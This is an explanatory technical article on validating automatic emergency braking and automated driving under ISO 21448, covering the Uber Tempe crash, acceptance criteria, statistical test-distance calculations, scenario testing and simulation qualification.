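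An average miss rate does not show how often this pattern occurs. Suppose a detector misses 5% of images. If the misses are independent, 19 or more occur in about one approach in 5,000. But if all the misses come from one unusual type of trailer, which makes up 5% of approaches and which the detector never recognises, the pattern occurs in one approach in 20. The risk is then about 250 times as high, although the average miss rate is the same.

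Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked their method on a real automated driving program in a detailed simulator. Their model predicted that the simulated car could safely miss up to 16 consecutive images. They ran 100 simulations for each number of consecutive misses. With 23 misses there were no collisions, with 24 the car crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it crashed every time. The prediction was conservative, mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could while it was missing images.

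The two researchers also dispute part of the standard, arguing that identifying triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary for AI components. A detector may miss a car because of an accidental combination of background and image noise that nobody could describe. They think it is enough to divide the conditions into groups and measure the error rate in each. This works for estimating risk, provided the groups are fine enough to reveal a problem like the trailer. It works less well for fixing the detector, because a team that doesn't know why it fails can only guess what to change. MoSAFE also needs readable outputs between components, so it doesn't suit systems made mostly of neural networks that pass internal codes to one another.

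### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, used radar, lidar (a laser scanner) and a camera (KPBS, 2019).

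The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) and was still more than 110 metres away, while the example AEB would need only about 31 metres to stop. But the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It changed its classification several times and identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, explains that the system reset its tracking with each change, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. The design then ruled out emergency braking to soften a collision and relied on the operator, who was looking at her phone. The operator looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

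NTSB does not use SOTIF terms, and the first version of the SOTIF standard appeared only ten months after the crash. Applied to the findings, its vocabulary gives the following:

| Cause | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not expect pedestrians outside crosswalks | Specification insufficiency | People often cross elsewhere, and the design did not provide for it |
| The classification kept changing | Performance insufficiency | The software could not reliably recognise a person with a bicycle |
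| Each new classification erased the record of movement | Specification insufficiency | The tracker followed a poor design rule |
| No emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable | Specification insufficiency | The developers left this task to the operator |
| Uber had switched off Volvo's own AEB and collision warning | Specification insufficiency | The developers removed a safeguard without fully replacing it |
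| The operator was looking at her phone | Foreseeable indirect misuse | It did not cause the missed braking but prevented a rescue |

Herzberg's crossing, at night and away from a crosswalk, was the triggering condition. Most of the entries are decisions that a better sensor would not have changed. One such decision was to go without emergency braking. If the example AEB had acted 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 64 km/h, it would have cut the impact speed from the actual 63 km/h to roughly 28 km/h.

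The last row is open to dispute. Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video, which a strict reader could call a deliberate violation, making it feature abuse and outside SOTIF. NTSB's analysis supports calling it misuse. The investigators described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works well. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing causes. Indirect misuse usually occurs alongside a second insufficiency, which here was the lack of an effective check on the operator. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one.

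### Changing the design

Clause 8 of ISO 21448 groups the possible responses. The most direct response is to improve the sensors or algorithms, which removes the weakness and keeps the whole function available. For the steel plate, this could mean a radar that measures height. Fortune reported that, after the Tempe crash, Uber told NTSB its new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. However, a developer can seldom be sure that an improvement is complete. Hanselaar and colleagues point to a study of an improved pedestrian detector in which the first illustration shows a partly hidden pedestrian that the detector missed.

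Restricting the function is cheaper and takes effect at once, but it makes the function less useful. For AEB this loss is large, because switching it off at speeds where it works badly removes protection where crashes are worst. A restriction also works only if the system can recognise when it applies. In Abbaspour and colleagues' motorway example, the hazard arose because the software could wrongly judge a road to be suitable.

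Handing control back to the driver works only if the driver has time to take it. Fu and colleagues warn that the time may be too short, and in the Tempe crash one second was not enough. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts only when the driver has not, so there may be no attentive driver to hand control to, though an early warning can still help.

Measures against misuse protect the driver's role as a backup. They include a camera that detects an inattentive driver, a function that activates only on suitable roads, and clearer displays. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, which supports such measures. But these measures don't fix the original weakness, and a monitoring camera has its own weaknesses.

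### Channels that check each other

All these measures address known weaknesses. To address some unknown ones, a car can carry several driving systems, or channels, built differently in the hope that they will not all fail at once. When the channels disagree, something may be wrong, but the car cannot determine which channel is right.

The Safety Shell, which Hanselaar and colleagues propose, checks every channel's planned path against every channel's model of the road. It calculates the probability and severity of a collision for each path, then uses these to calculate how much time is left before emergency braking, the last resort, would have to begin. In one simulation, the preferred channel located a pedestrian far from the road, while the second detected the pedestrian about to step into the lane. With 1.6 seconds left, the car stayed with the preferred channel in case that channel corrected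 itself. At 1.5 seconds, the car switched to the second channel and continued safely.

The researchers compared the Safety Shell with simpler designs by injecting errors into simulated cars. When only the main channel had an error, a car without cross-checking crashed in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the error, and cars with cross-checking never crashed. A car with a simple monitor that can only stop it never completed the journey, while a car with the Safety Shell always did. When a monitor's second channel falsely detected a pedestrian in the lane, the car braked at 8 m/s², whereas braking with the Safety Shell averaged 0.2 m/s².

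The advantage disappeared when two channels shared a weakness. When both missed the same object, the two-channel Safety Shell crashed every time. A third channel prevented all of these crashes, but only because the researchers had not given it the same error. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are. The section on testing discusses how much statistical credit redundancy deserves.

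Fu and colleagues provide some evidence that real systems fail at different moments. They ran three existing driving programs through the same eleven simulated scenarios and found 42 wrong outputs. The most capable program, Baidu's Apollo, detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while the more limited Autoware.Auto detected the cyclist earlier. The scenarios all took place at one junction in clear weather, and two of the programs were designed for parking and motorways, so some of the differences are unsurprising.

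### When a fix creates a new hazard

The obvious fix for the steel plate is to require both the camera and the radar to detect an obstacle before the car brakes. If the camera wrongly confirms one in 200 of the plates that the radar mistakes for obstacles, needless stops for plates fall from one per 500,000 km to one per 100 million km. But the car now misses an obstacle whenever either sensor does. In fog, it therefore fails to brake for obstacles that the camera misses, which is the problem the radar was meant to solve. The team could let the car brake on radar alone in fog, but the car would then need a reliable fog detector, and "wrong weather classification" is one of Fu and colleagues' 16 types of error.

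Even changing a single number can have this effect. A detector gives each object a confidence score, and AEB brakes only when the score is above a threshold. In the invented figures below, the driver does not brake for 20 obstacles per million km. Someone is injured in half of the cases where AEB also fails to brake, and in one in a hundred needless stops.

| Threshold | Needless stops per million km | Missed brakings per million km | Injuries from needless stops | Injuries from missed brakings |
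|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.005 | 2 |

A manufacturer that wanted fewer complaints about needless braking might choose a threshold of 0.9. Complaints would fall by 95%, but injuries would rise from 0.3 to about 2 per million km. The lowest threshold causes the fewest injuries overall, but it puts the most risk on drivers behind. If a separate limit capped injuries to those drivers at 0.05 per million km, the manufacturer would have to choose 0.7 and accept more injuries in total. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the manufacturer would need a better detector.

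According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had taken the more drastic step of disabling the system's emergency braking and steering because these were known to behave erratically. This prevented erratic interventions but also removed the car's own last defence against a collision. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's AEB available again during automated driving, which the NTSB said restored a layer of safety.

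## Setting the acceptable risk and calculating how much testing it takes

Some needless stops will remain however well engineers improve a detector. Before testing begins, the manufacturer has to decide how many it can justify and how much driving would show that the car stays below that number. ISO 21448 calls the first the acceptance criterion, which represents "the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", and the second the validation target, which is the value a manufacturer uses to argue that it has met the criterion. For AEB, the criterion might be at most one rear-end collision per so many million kilometres, and the target might be a distance that test cars must cover without a needless stop.

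In 2019, ISO still gave a validation target as an example of an acceptance criterion. Separating the two is useful because one criterion can need several targets, such as a distance on the road and a pass rate in simulation. Neither the criterion nor its targets have to be numbers. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* points out that the mandatory parts of ISO 21448 allow manufacturers to evaluate every risk qualitatively, even though the standard's examples strongly favour numbers.

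### Four principles, several answers

Clause 6.5 of the 2022 ISO standard covers acceptance criteria, and Betschinske and colleagues list the four principles the standard offers for justifying them. Under "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a manufacturer keeps reducing the risk until further reduction would require an unreasonable sacrifice, for example in cost. Under "globally at least as good" (GAMAB, after the French), a new system may not be significantly riskier than existing systems with comparable functions and hazards. Under minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a new technology may add only a small fraction to the death rate from natural causes in the age group where that rate is lowest. Under a positive risk balance (PRB), the system has to prevent more harm than it causes. Manufacturers may use other principles, but Betschinske and colleagues know of only one, "effectively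 no fleet incidents".

The four can give conflicting results for the same product. In this invented example, all figures are collisions per billion kilometres. Cars without AEB run into the vehicle ahead 260 times. A new AEB system prevents 100 of these collisions, but its needless stops cause 20 collisions from behind. The manufacturer's previous AEB prevented 60 and caused 10. A better radar would reduce the collisions caused by the new system from 20 to 5.

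| Principle | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PRB | 100 prevented, 20 caused | Accept |
| GAMAB, all hazards together | Net benefit of 80, against 50 for the old system | Accept |
| GAMAB, needless braking alone | 20 caused, against 10 for the old system | Reject |
| ALARP | The radar would prevent 15 more collisions, worth about €60 per car | Reject if the radar costs €40, accept if it costs €400 |
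| MEM | 0.03 deaths per 100,000 people a year, against a limit of 1 | Accept |

The ALARP row assumes that a car covers 200,000 km in its life and that a collision costs €20,000. The MEM row assumes 15,000 km per person a year and one death per thousand collisions. It also assumes that the lowest natural death rate is 2 in 10,000 a year and lets a technology add at most a twentieth of that rate.

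MEM is the least strict limit here because it ignores the system's benefit, so an AEB system that prevented no collisions would pass just as easily. PRB gives the manufacturer no reason to buy the radar, since the risk balance is already positive without it. ALARP does give a reason, but whether it requires the radar depends on the monetary value placed on preventing a collision.

What GAMAB requires depends on the comparison chosen. In 2019, ISO supported the more generous reading by allowing a manufacturer to accept more risk from one hazard if reductions elsewhere made up for it. For driverless cars, even the choice of existing system is open to dispute. A paper from the University of York notes that one could compare such a car with an average human driver, but could equally argue that it is a fundamentally new technology and doesn't replace a driver.

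None of these calculations includes the risk that AEB shifts onto drivers behind. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, treat such transfers of risk as an ethical matter, along with ALARP judgements. The York paper compares an overall positive balance to average utilitarianism and suggests that this would probably not satisfy society or the courts after an avoidable accident.

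Koopman and Widen treat overall risk as only one of several constraints, and they also want a positive risk balance to hold under comparable conditions. If a manufacturer compared new cars in good weather with the average of all cars in all weather, it would credit its system with safety that comes from the age of the cars and the good weather.

### From accident statistics to a maximum rate

Manufacturers usually base their numbers on records of human driving. According to *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), current approaches rely heavily on fatality databases and studies of everyday driving. In the AEB example in ISO 21448, the system may not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues read this limit as a positive risk balance, whereas ISO's 2019 text described its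 AEB target as complying with GAMAB.

The benchmark B is the average distance between collisions:

B = M / A

M is the distance that all vehicles cover in a year, and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. NHTSA puts the number of police-reported rear-end crashes in the United States in 2019 at nearly 2.2 million. If American vehicles covered about 5 trillion km that year (an assumed round figure), B would be about 2.3 million km. The running example assumes a market where vehicles cover 1 trillion km and have 260,000 rear-end collisions in a year, which gives B = 3.85 million km. The acceptance rate A_H, the highest rate the manufacturer may accept, is then 1/B, or 0.26 per million km.

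Several adjustments can change this figure. Where M and A are uncertain, ISO suggests combining the highest plausible distance with the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the limit stricter. A safety factor can tighten it further. Another factor excludes collisions that followed justified braking, since these provide little evidence about needless stops. If 80% of the collisions remain after this exclusion and the manufacturer applies a safety factor of 2, the limit tightens from one event per 3.85 million km to one per 9.6 million.

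The benchmark is strict in treating every needless stop as if it ended in a collision. However, it is also lenient, because AEB cannot prevent all the rear-end collisions in the statistics, as Betschinske and colleagues point out. If AEB prevents only 100 of every 260, as in the example above, a true risk balance would allow it to cause at most 100, and the limit would be 0.1 per million km.

### The distance without an event

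The next step is to work out how far the test cars must drive. This calculation assumes that needless stops occur independently and at a constant average rate, so their number over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. If the true rate is R per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in d kilometres is e^(−R·d).

A system exactly at the limit therefore passes an event-free test with probability e^(−A_H·d). The manufacturer chooses how large this chance may be, calls it α, and solves for the distance:

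d = −ln(α) / A_H

Worse systems pass less often, so α is the highest chance of any unacceptable system passing. The confidence level is 1 − α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so the cars must drive about three times the benchmark distance without a needless stop.

The ISO standard uses α for the confidence and gives the required test distance as −ln(1 − α)/λ, where λ is the maximum rate. Other texts use α for one minus the confidence, which makes the formula −ln(α)/λ. An engineer who put 0.95 into that version would plan about 200,000 km of testing instead of 11.5 million.

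A test can also allow a few events. With k events allowed and m = A_H·d, the distance must satisfy

e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!) ≤ α

For one event and α = 0.05, m is about 4.74. The table gives the resulting distances for a limit of one event per 3.85 million km, and the chance that systems of different quality pass:

| Confidence and events allowed | Distance (million km) | Passes if at the limit | Passes at half the accepted rate | Passes at a tenth of the accepted rate |
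|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63%, none | 3.85 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 95%, none | 11.5 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 95%, one | 18.3 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 99%, none | 17.7 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

ISO prescribes no confidence level. A note in the 2019 text uses 63%, at which the test distance equals the benchmark. This makes the calculation easy, but the evidence is weak because more than a third of systems at the limit would pass. Betschinske and colleagues warn that an unjustified cut in confidence conflicts with ALARP and that others may see it as negligence.

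Testing at 95% confidence limits the chance that an unacceptable system passes to 5%. This does not make a system that passes 95% likely to be acceptable. Suppose that nine out of ten designs that reach testing are just over the accepted rate and the other has a tenth of that rate. The poor designs rarely pass, but there are so many of them that about 38% of the designs that passed would be unacceptable. To judge a particular system that has passed, an engineer also needs to estimate how good it was likely to be before testing.

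### What the test costs a good system

The table also shows how often systems that are better than the limit still fail the event-free test. At 95% confidence, a system with half the accepted rate fails 78% of the time, and one with a tenth of the accepted rate fails about one time in four. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a rate about 28 times lower than the accepted rate.

Allowing more events separates good systems from bad ones more reliably but requires a longer test. With five events allowed, a system with half the accepted event rate would pass 57% of the time, and the test would take 40 million km.

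The team has to set the number of allowed events before the test starts. Suppose it plans for none, sees one after 8 million km and decides to continue to 18.3 million km, the distance required when one event is allowed. A system exactly at the acceptable risk limit could then pass under either plan, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the team has to modify the system and then restart the test from zero.

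Starting the test again after each modification gives a system more chances to pass by luck. If the modifications change nothing that matters, a system at the limit has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five full attempts. According to ISO's 2019 text, the extra driving needed for the same confidence after an early failure can also exceed the original distance. An assessor should therefore ask for the results of the failed tests as well as the successful one, and for evidence that each modification removed the cause of the failure.

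There must be a limit on missed braking as well as needless braking, because an AEB system that never brakes would pass every test in the table. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), developers tune AEB for extremely few false alarms, even though the system then fails to brake before more collisions, and they switch the function off at high speeds, where a false alarm would be most dangerous.

### "Driving to Safety"

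In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, made the problem of test distance widely known with "Driving to Safety", which examined how many miles automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The distance is long because deaths are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the vehicles' death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate at the time, the formula requires 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

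Testing AEB over the required distance is feasible because rear-end collisions are far more common than deaths. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes an AEB model that ran in shadow mode for its first 10 million km. It logged each decision to brake without applying the brakes, and experts reviewed every decision and double-checked the results. The purpose was to compare correct with false activations, not to pass an event-free test, but the distance is similar. If the experts had found no false activations, 10 million km would support a limit of one per 3.3 million km at 95% confidence, slightly short of the 3.85 million km in the running example.

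The next section describes ways to shorten the testing, and a later one applies the same calculation to conversations with an AI model.

### Splitting harm into exposure, control and severity

The distances above count every needless stop as a collision. A manufacturer can justify a shorter test by estimating how often a stop really leads to harm. ISO 21448 gives this formula in an annex:

A_H = R_HB · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)

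R_HB is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour, here needless braking. P(E|HB) is the probability of exposure, which means the braking happens where it can do harm, for example with a car close behind. P(C|E) is the probability that nobody then controls the situation. P(S|C) is the probability that the outcome is severe enough to count under the acceptance criterion.

| Factor | Illustrative value | Meaning for AEB |
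|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.25 | A car is following closely in one stop out of four |
| Lack of control | 0.2 | One in five of these drivers cannot avoid a collision |
| Severity | 0.5 | Half of the collisions are bad enough to appear in police statistics |
| Product | 0.025 | One stop in 40 leads to a collision that counts |

With these values, the tolerable rate rises fortyfold to one needless stop per 96,000 km, and the event-free distance needed for 95% confidence falls from 11.5 million km to 288,000 km. At that rate, a person who drives 15,000 km a year would have a needless emergency stop about every six years. Many owners would find this unacceptable, so the manufacturer may want a stricter limit for commercial reasons alone.

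The 2019 text shows how to obtain such factors by simulation. One car follows another at the same speed, and the car in front brakes for no reason at up to 0.9 g. Each run draws the gap between the cars and the following driver's reaction time from known distributions, and the simulation counts the collisions over many runs. Engineers repeat this for each range of speeds, because the share of runs that end in a collision depends heavily on speed. Multiplying this share by the distance between collisions in the accident statistics gives the distance to test in that speed range.

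*Mileage Accumulation Target Identification for Autonomous Emergency Braking System Validation* (Koralla, Ravjani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for medium and heavy trucks in India. It combines the probability of hazardous behaviour with controllability and severity to get a target rate, then calculates the test distance. It considers both accidents and fatalities, each with its own benchmark and severity factor.

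An error in any factor changes the target proportionally. If close followers are present in half of all needless stops instead of the assumed quarter, the true risk is twice as high and the test is half as long as it should be. If the engineers also estimate the lack of control at half its true value, the test is only a quarter as long as it should be. A system that only just met the resulting target would cause about one collision per million kilometres instead of one per 3.85 million.

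Correlation between the factors causes a similar error. Suppose that half of the needless stops happen in dense traffic, where a car follows closely 45% of the time and 36% of those drivers cannot stop in time. The other half happen on open roads, where the figures are 5% and 4%. The averages are still 25% and 20%, as in the table, and their product is 5%. But because both rates are higher in dense traffic, the true share of stops that end in a collision is 8.2%, and the event-free distance should be about 473,000 km instead of 288,000 km.

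*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* identifies this as one of three faults in ISO's formula. The severity factor, for example, should be conditional on the exposure and the behaviour as well as on the loss of control. Another fault is that the formula deals with a single hazardous behaviour. If AEB can cause rear-end collisions both by braking for nothing and by braking too hard for a real obstacle, and each behaviour gets the full limit, the total can reach twice the limit. The same paper proposes adding up all known combinations of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that lead to a harm H:

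P(H) ≤ sum of P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T)

Each factor is now conditional on everything before it. The sum can overstate the risk where combinations overlap, which errs on the safe side. But like a cause tree, the sum covers only the combinations that engineers have identified.

The third fault is to treat the factors as depending only on traffic, when they also depend on the system. If a new software version brakes harder, the driver behind has less time to react, so the old value for lack of control no longer applies. For driverless cars, even the exposure depends on the system, since the car chooses its own route. Choosing motorways more often, for example, would change how often it drives behind a truck.

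The formula also does not account for the statistical uncertainty in the factors. A cautious team can do so by splitting its 5% error allowance in two. It uses a value for the product of the factors that has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, and runs the road test at 97.5% confidence. The combined confidence is then at least 95%. For a given value of the product, the higher confidence level lengthens the test by 23%, and using the cautious value lengthens it further.

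### When the assumptions fail

A constant rate is plausible only if the test cars drive where customers drive. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) ran a simplified AEB on traffic recordings made by drones. It never triggered in almost 36,000 km of highway driving. At intersections, they could evaluate 169 activations from 602 km. Some of these were justified, and a production system would trigger far less often, but the contrast shows that a rate measured on highways is a poor guide to the rate in cities.

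The same applies to weather and light. Suppose 90% of needless stops occur in low sun, which makes up 5% of customers' driving but only 1% of the test. The test cars would then stop needlessly at less than a third of the real rate, and a system exactly at the acceptable limit would pass the 95% test 43% of the time. ISO's 2019 example therefore specifies the mix in advance, with 15% of the data from dusk and 5% from fog.

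Even with a correct mix of conditions, an AEB system can meet its overall target while performing much worse in fog, because fog contributes so little to the total. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviews earlier work on performance targets for SOTIF and finds none that examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

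Events are not independent when one cause produces many of them. For example, a test car may stop needlessly each time it passes the same misleading sign. If needless stops come in batches of ten, there are only a tenth as many separate chances to discover the problem, and a system at the limit would complete 11.5 million km without an event 74% of the time instead of 5%.

Such batches also concentrate the risk on a few people. In a hypothetical fleet of a million cars that covers 15 billion km a year, eight commuters might regularly pass a structure that always triggers the brakes. If each of them has 440 needless stops a year, the fleet average is still only 0.23 per million km, which is within the limit. ISO gave a similar example in 2019, of a structure that always makes AEB brake excessively. The 2022 standard therefore also requires that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable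 risk for specific road users.

The software also has to stay the same during the test. A hundred test cars that each cover 500 km a day need 231 days to drive 11.5 million km, and few developers leave their software unchanged for that long. If they update it every 30 days, each version drives 1.5 million km, and an event-free month supports the limit with only 32% confidence. Developers can add the months together only if the updates did not affect needless braking. Betschinske and colleagues caution that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly. According to ISO's 2019 text, the distance between unwanted events can be expected to rise as engineers correct errors and to drop again whenever they add a function.

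Finally, somebody has to decide which activations were needless. Betschinske and Peters found three definitions of necessary braking in the literature: braking that the user expects, braking in a situation that is dangerous by some measure, and braking without which a collision would have occurred. None is enough to decide every case, so companies often rely on human reviewers, who may disagree. A reviewer who doesn't know which object triggered the brakes may also judge a stop for a ghost object necessary because the traffic looked dangerous. If reviewers excuse half of all needless stops, a system at the limit passes the 95% test 22% of the time.

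Betschinske and Peters propose a fixed rule instead. It compares the collision the system predicted with what the other road user actually did, assuming the driver had continued on the same path without braking. They designed the rule so that any mistakes classify justified stops as needless, not the reverse. This protects the public but makes the event-free test even harder for a good system to pass, so they suggest combining the rule with human review.

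## Testing known scenarios and searching for unknown ones

Once engineers have set the validation targets, they test the scenarios they already know could be hazardous, such as a stationary car in fog. They also search for unknown scenarios by driving and collecting data, and estimate how much they have missed.

### Testing the parts and the whole car

According to Betschinske and colleagues' summary, the methods in ISO 21448 for known scenarios cover individual components as well as the complete system. To test the sensing of the example AEB, engineers could park a car on a track, drive towards it in measured fog and record the distance at which the camera first detects it. To test planning, they could feed the software made-up lists of objects, some late or wrong, and check when it commands braking. These tests need neither a camera nor a road, so a computer can run thousands of them overnight.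 To test actuation, they would command full braking on dry and wet surfaces and measure the delay and the deceleration. Finally, they would drive the complete car at a soft dummy vehicle.

The last test is necessary because parts that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the planner confirms an object only after it is detected in several consecutive images, and restarts the count if one image misses it. The camera test recorded only the first detection, and the planner test used objects that never flickered, so both parts passed. On the track, a flickering detection could still delay braking until it is too late.

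Test tracks let engineers repeat rare events safely with a real car. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that the surroundings are much simpler than on a public road, that it is hard to control every participant precisely, and that engineers can't choose the weather. Recording the sensor data reduces the cost. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Moritz Werling of BMW and three colleagues, describes how engineers run each new software version on the recordings instead of repeating the drives.

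### Varying one scenario

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "the car approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, such as a speed of 10 to 100 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so a team can run it.

The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly. Ten speeds, five levels of road grip, five densities of fog, five sideways positions and eight types of vehicle make 10,000 combinations. Doubling the number of values for all but vehicle type makes 160,000. Testing fewer values saves work, but relies on the assumption that nothing surprising happens between them. Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that this assumption does not hold in general. For example, a camera might recognise a trailer standing straight or at 30 degrees but miss it at 17 degrees,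 where its side reflects the sun.

Engineers can also save work by finding out which parameters matter. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a team measures how far away a sensor detects a car that has stopped partly in the lane. The team varies four parameters: the stopped car's sideways offset, its angle, the approaching car's speed and the rain. In the first experiment, the team changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their low values. After 100 runs, only the offset and speed appear to matter. In the second experiment, the team tests all 16 combinations of high and low values, six times each. These 96 runs show that the angle matters too, and they narrow the uncertainty by about a third.

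The data in this example came from a known formula in which the angle has no effect at low speed and a strong effect at high speed. The results differed because the first experiment varied the angle only at low speed. An assessor who sees a long list of passed tests should therefore ask whether the team varied the conditions together.

"Full coverage" of a grid means only that the team has tested every combination on it. A grid without steel plates can reach 100% coverage and reveal nothing about steel plates. The share of tests passed is not a measure of risk either. To estimate risk, the team has to multiply each result by how often customers meet the situation. In this invented example, drivers fail to brake for a stationary vehicle 20 times per million km:

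| Condition | Share of these encounters | Collisions in simulation | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 85% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Wet road | 12% | 3% | 0.07 |
| Fog | 2% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Fog and wet road | 1% | 60% | 0.12 |

The total is 0.4 collisions per million km, and the rarest condition causes 30% of them. If the team ran equal numbers of tests in each condition, 18.5% of the tests would end in a collision, compared with 2% of customers' encounters.

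In June 2025, ISO published ISO 34505, which describes how to evaluate scenarios by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity, and how to turn them into test cases (ISO, 2025). Each test case has an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. The standard covers automated driving systems, so it does not formally apply to automatic emergency braking (AEB). Betschinske and colleagues found several measures of coverage in the literature but no specific threshold for sufficient coverage.

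### When a simulation counts as evidence

Simulation can cover far more cases than track testing. Werling and colleagues simulated 100,000 variations of the partly blocked lane, again with illustrative figures. They estimated 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters, give or take 1.1. At one encounter every 50 hours, the injury rate from this scenario alone was more than seven times human drivers' rate for all such injuries. They traced most of the risk to high speed, so they limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic in the next lane.

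The margin of 1.1 covers only chance variation between simulation runs, not the possibility that the model is wrong. Engineers check the model through back-to-back testing, in which they repeat a sample of the simulated cases with the real vehicle and compare the results.

How closely a simulation must match real tests depends on what it is used for. Suppose the simulated camera detects a stationary car at 60 metres and the real one at 55. At 60 km/h the error makes no difference, because the example AEB needs only about 22 metres to stop. At 100 km/h it needs nearly 57 metres, so the simulated car stops in time while the real one hits the stationary car at about 18 km/h. A team should therefore repeat with the real car the cases that the simulated car only just passes, and set the permitted difference before it sees the results. Agreement on a dry track is also little evidence that the simulation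 is accurate in fog.

Simulation is particularly weak at reproducing camera images. Betschinske and colleagues consider the available models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too inaccurate for simulation to replace road tests completely. In one of their methods, Werling and colleagues avoid simulating images by starting with the true positions of objects and adding the kinds of errors they have measured in real sensors. This makes the simulation faster and more realistic, but it can't reveal kinds of errors they haven't already measured.

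Until recently there was no international standard for judging a whole simulation environment. ISO (2026) published one on 7 October as a publicly available specification (PAS), ISO/PAS 34506, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Qualification of virtual test environments*. WMG at the University of Warwick co-led the work with Transport Canada.

The document sets criteria and procedures for open-loop and closed-loop simulation. In an open loop, the software receives recorded or generated data, but its decisions do not change what happens next. In a closed loop they do, so when the simulated car brakes, its distance from the car ahead changes. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification: how the simulation environment performs, how it is developed and how people use it.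 For AEB, an assessor might compare simulated and measured stopping distances, examine how the developers control changes to the simulator, and check that nobody has used a simulator tested only in dry weather to make claims about fog.

The ISO specification does not cover validating individual models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's dynamics, or evaluating the driving system itself. A manufacturer with a qualified test environment therefore still needs evidence that its camera model is accurate and its car is safe. The specification can support an application under UN Regulation 185, which requires manufacturers of automated driving systems to show that their test environments are credible, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. AEB is again formally outside the specification's scope, although Highways News reports that the principles can apply beyond road vehicles.

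### Looking for what nobody has listed

For unknown scenarios, ISO 21448 recommends exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over long periods. In exploratory driving, a team looks for variety. It might send cars to mountain villages in winter or past unusual roadworks, and have engineers examine every wrong detection. This is a good way to find causes such as steel plates, but the rate of events in these drives does not represent customers' driving.

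Cars already on the road can supply much more data, but Werling and colleagues note that these cars usually have older sensors. The data can show how often a vehicle blocks part of a lane, but not how well the new sensors will detect it. To find that out, BMW also needed development cars with the new equipment and track tests of the rare cases. How the data is collected can also hide scenarios. If cars save data only when the old AEB brakes, the team will never see an obstacle that the old AEB missed, however many kilometres the cars drive.

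A manufacturer can also run the new function silently in customers' cars, in shadow mode. If the software would have braked hard but the driver continued without incident, braking was probably unnecessary. If the driver braked hard and the software did not react, the software may have missed something. A fleet of 100,000 suitably equipped cars, each driving 15,000 km a year, would cover the 11.5 million km of the event-free test in under three days.

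Silent running is better at finding needless braking than missed or late braking. Attentive drivers usually slow down long before AEB would have to act, so the software seldom encounters the emergencies it is designed for. If neither the driver nor the software detects a hazard, and no collision follows, there may be no record of it. Silent running also cannot show how the driver behind would have responded if the car had braked.

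### Estimating what remains unseen

The rate at which a team finds new kinds of problem gives some indication of how much it has missed. The statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed an estimate that requires only counting. If n observations include f₁ types that have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is about

f₁ / n

Suppose the test cars record 2,000 wrong detections and engineers sort them by cause. If 30 causes have appeared exactly once, about 1.5% of future wrong detections will have a cause nobody has seen.

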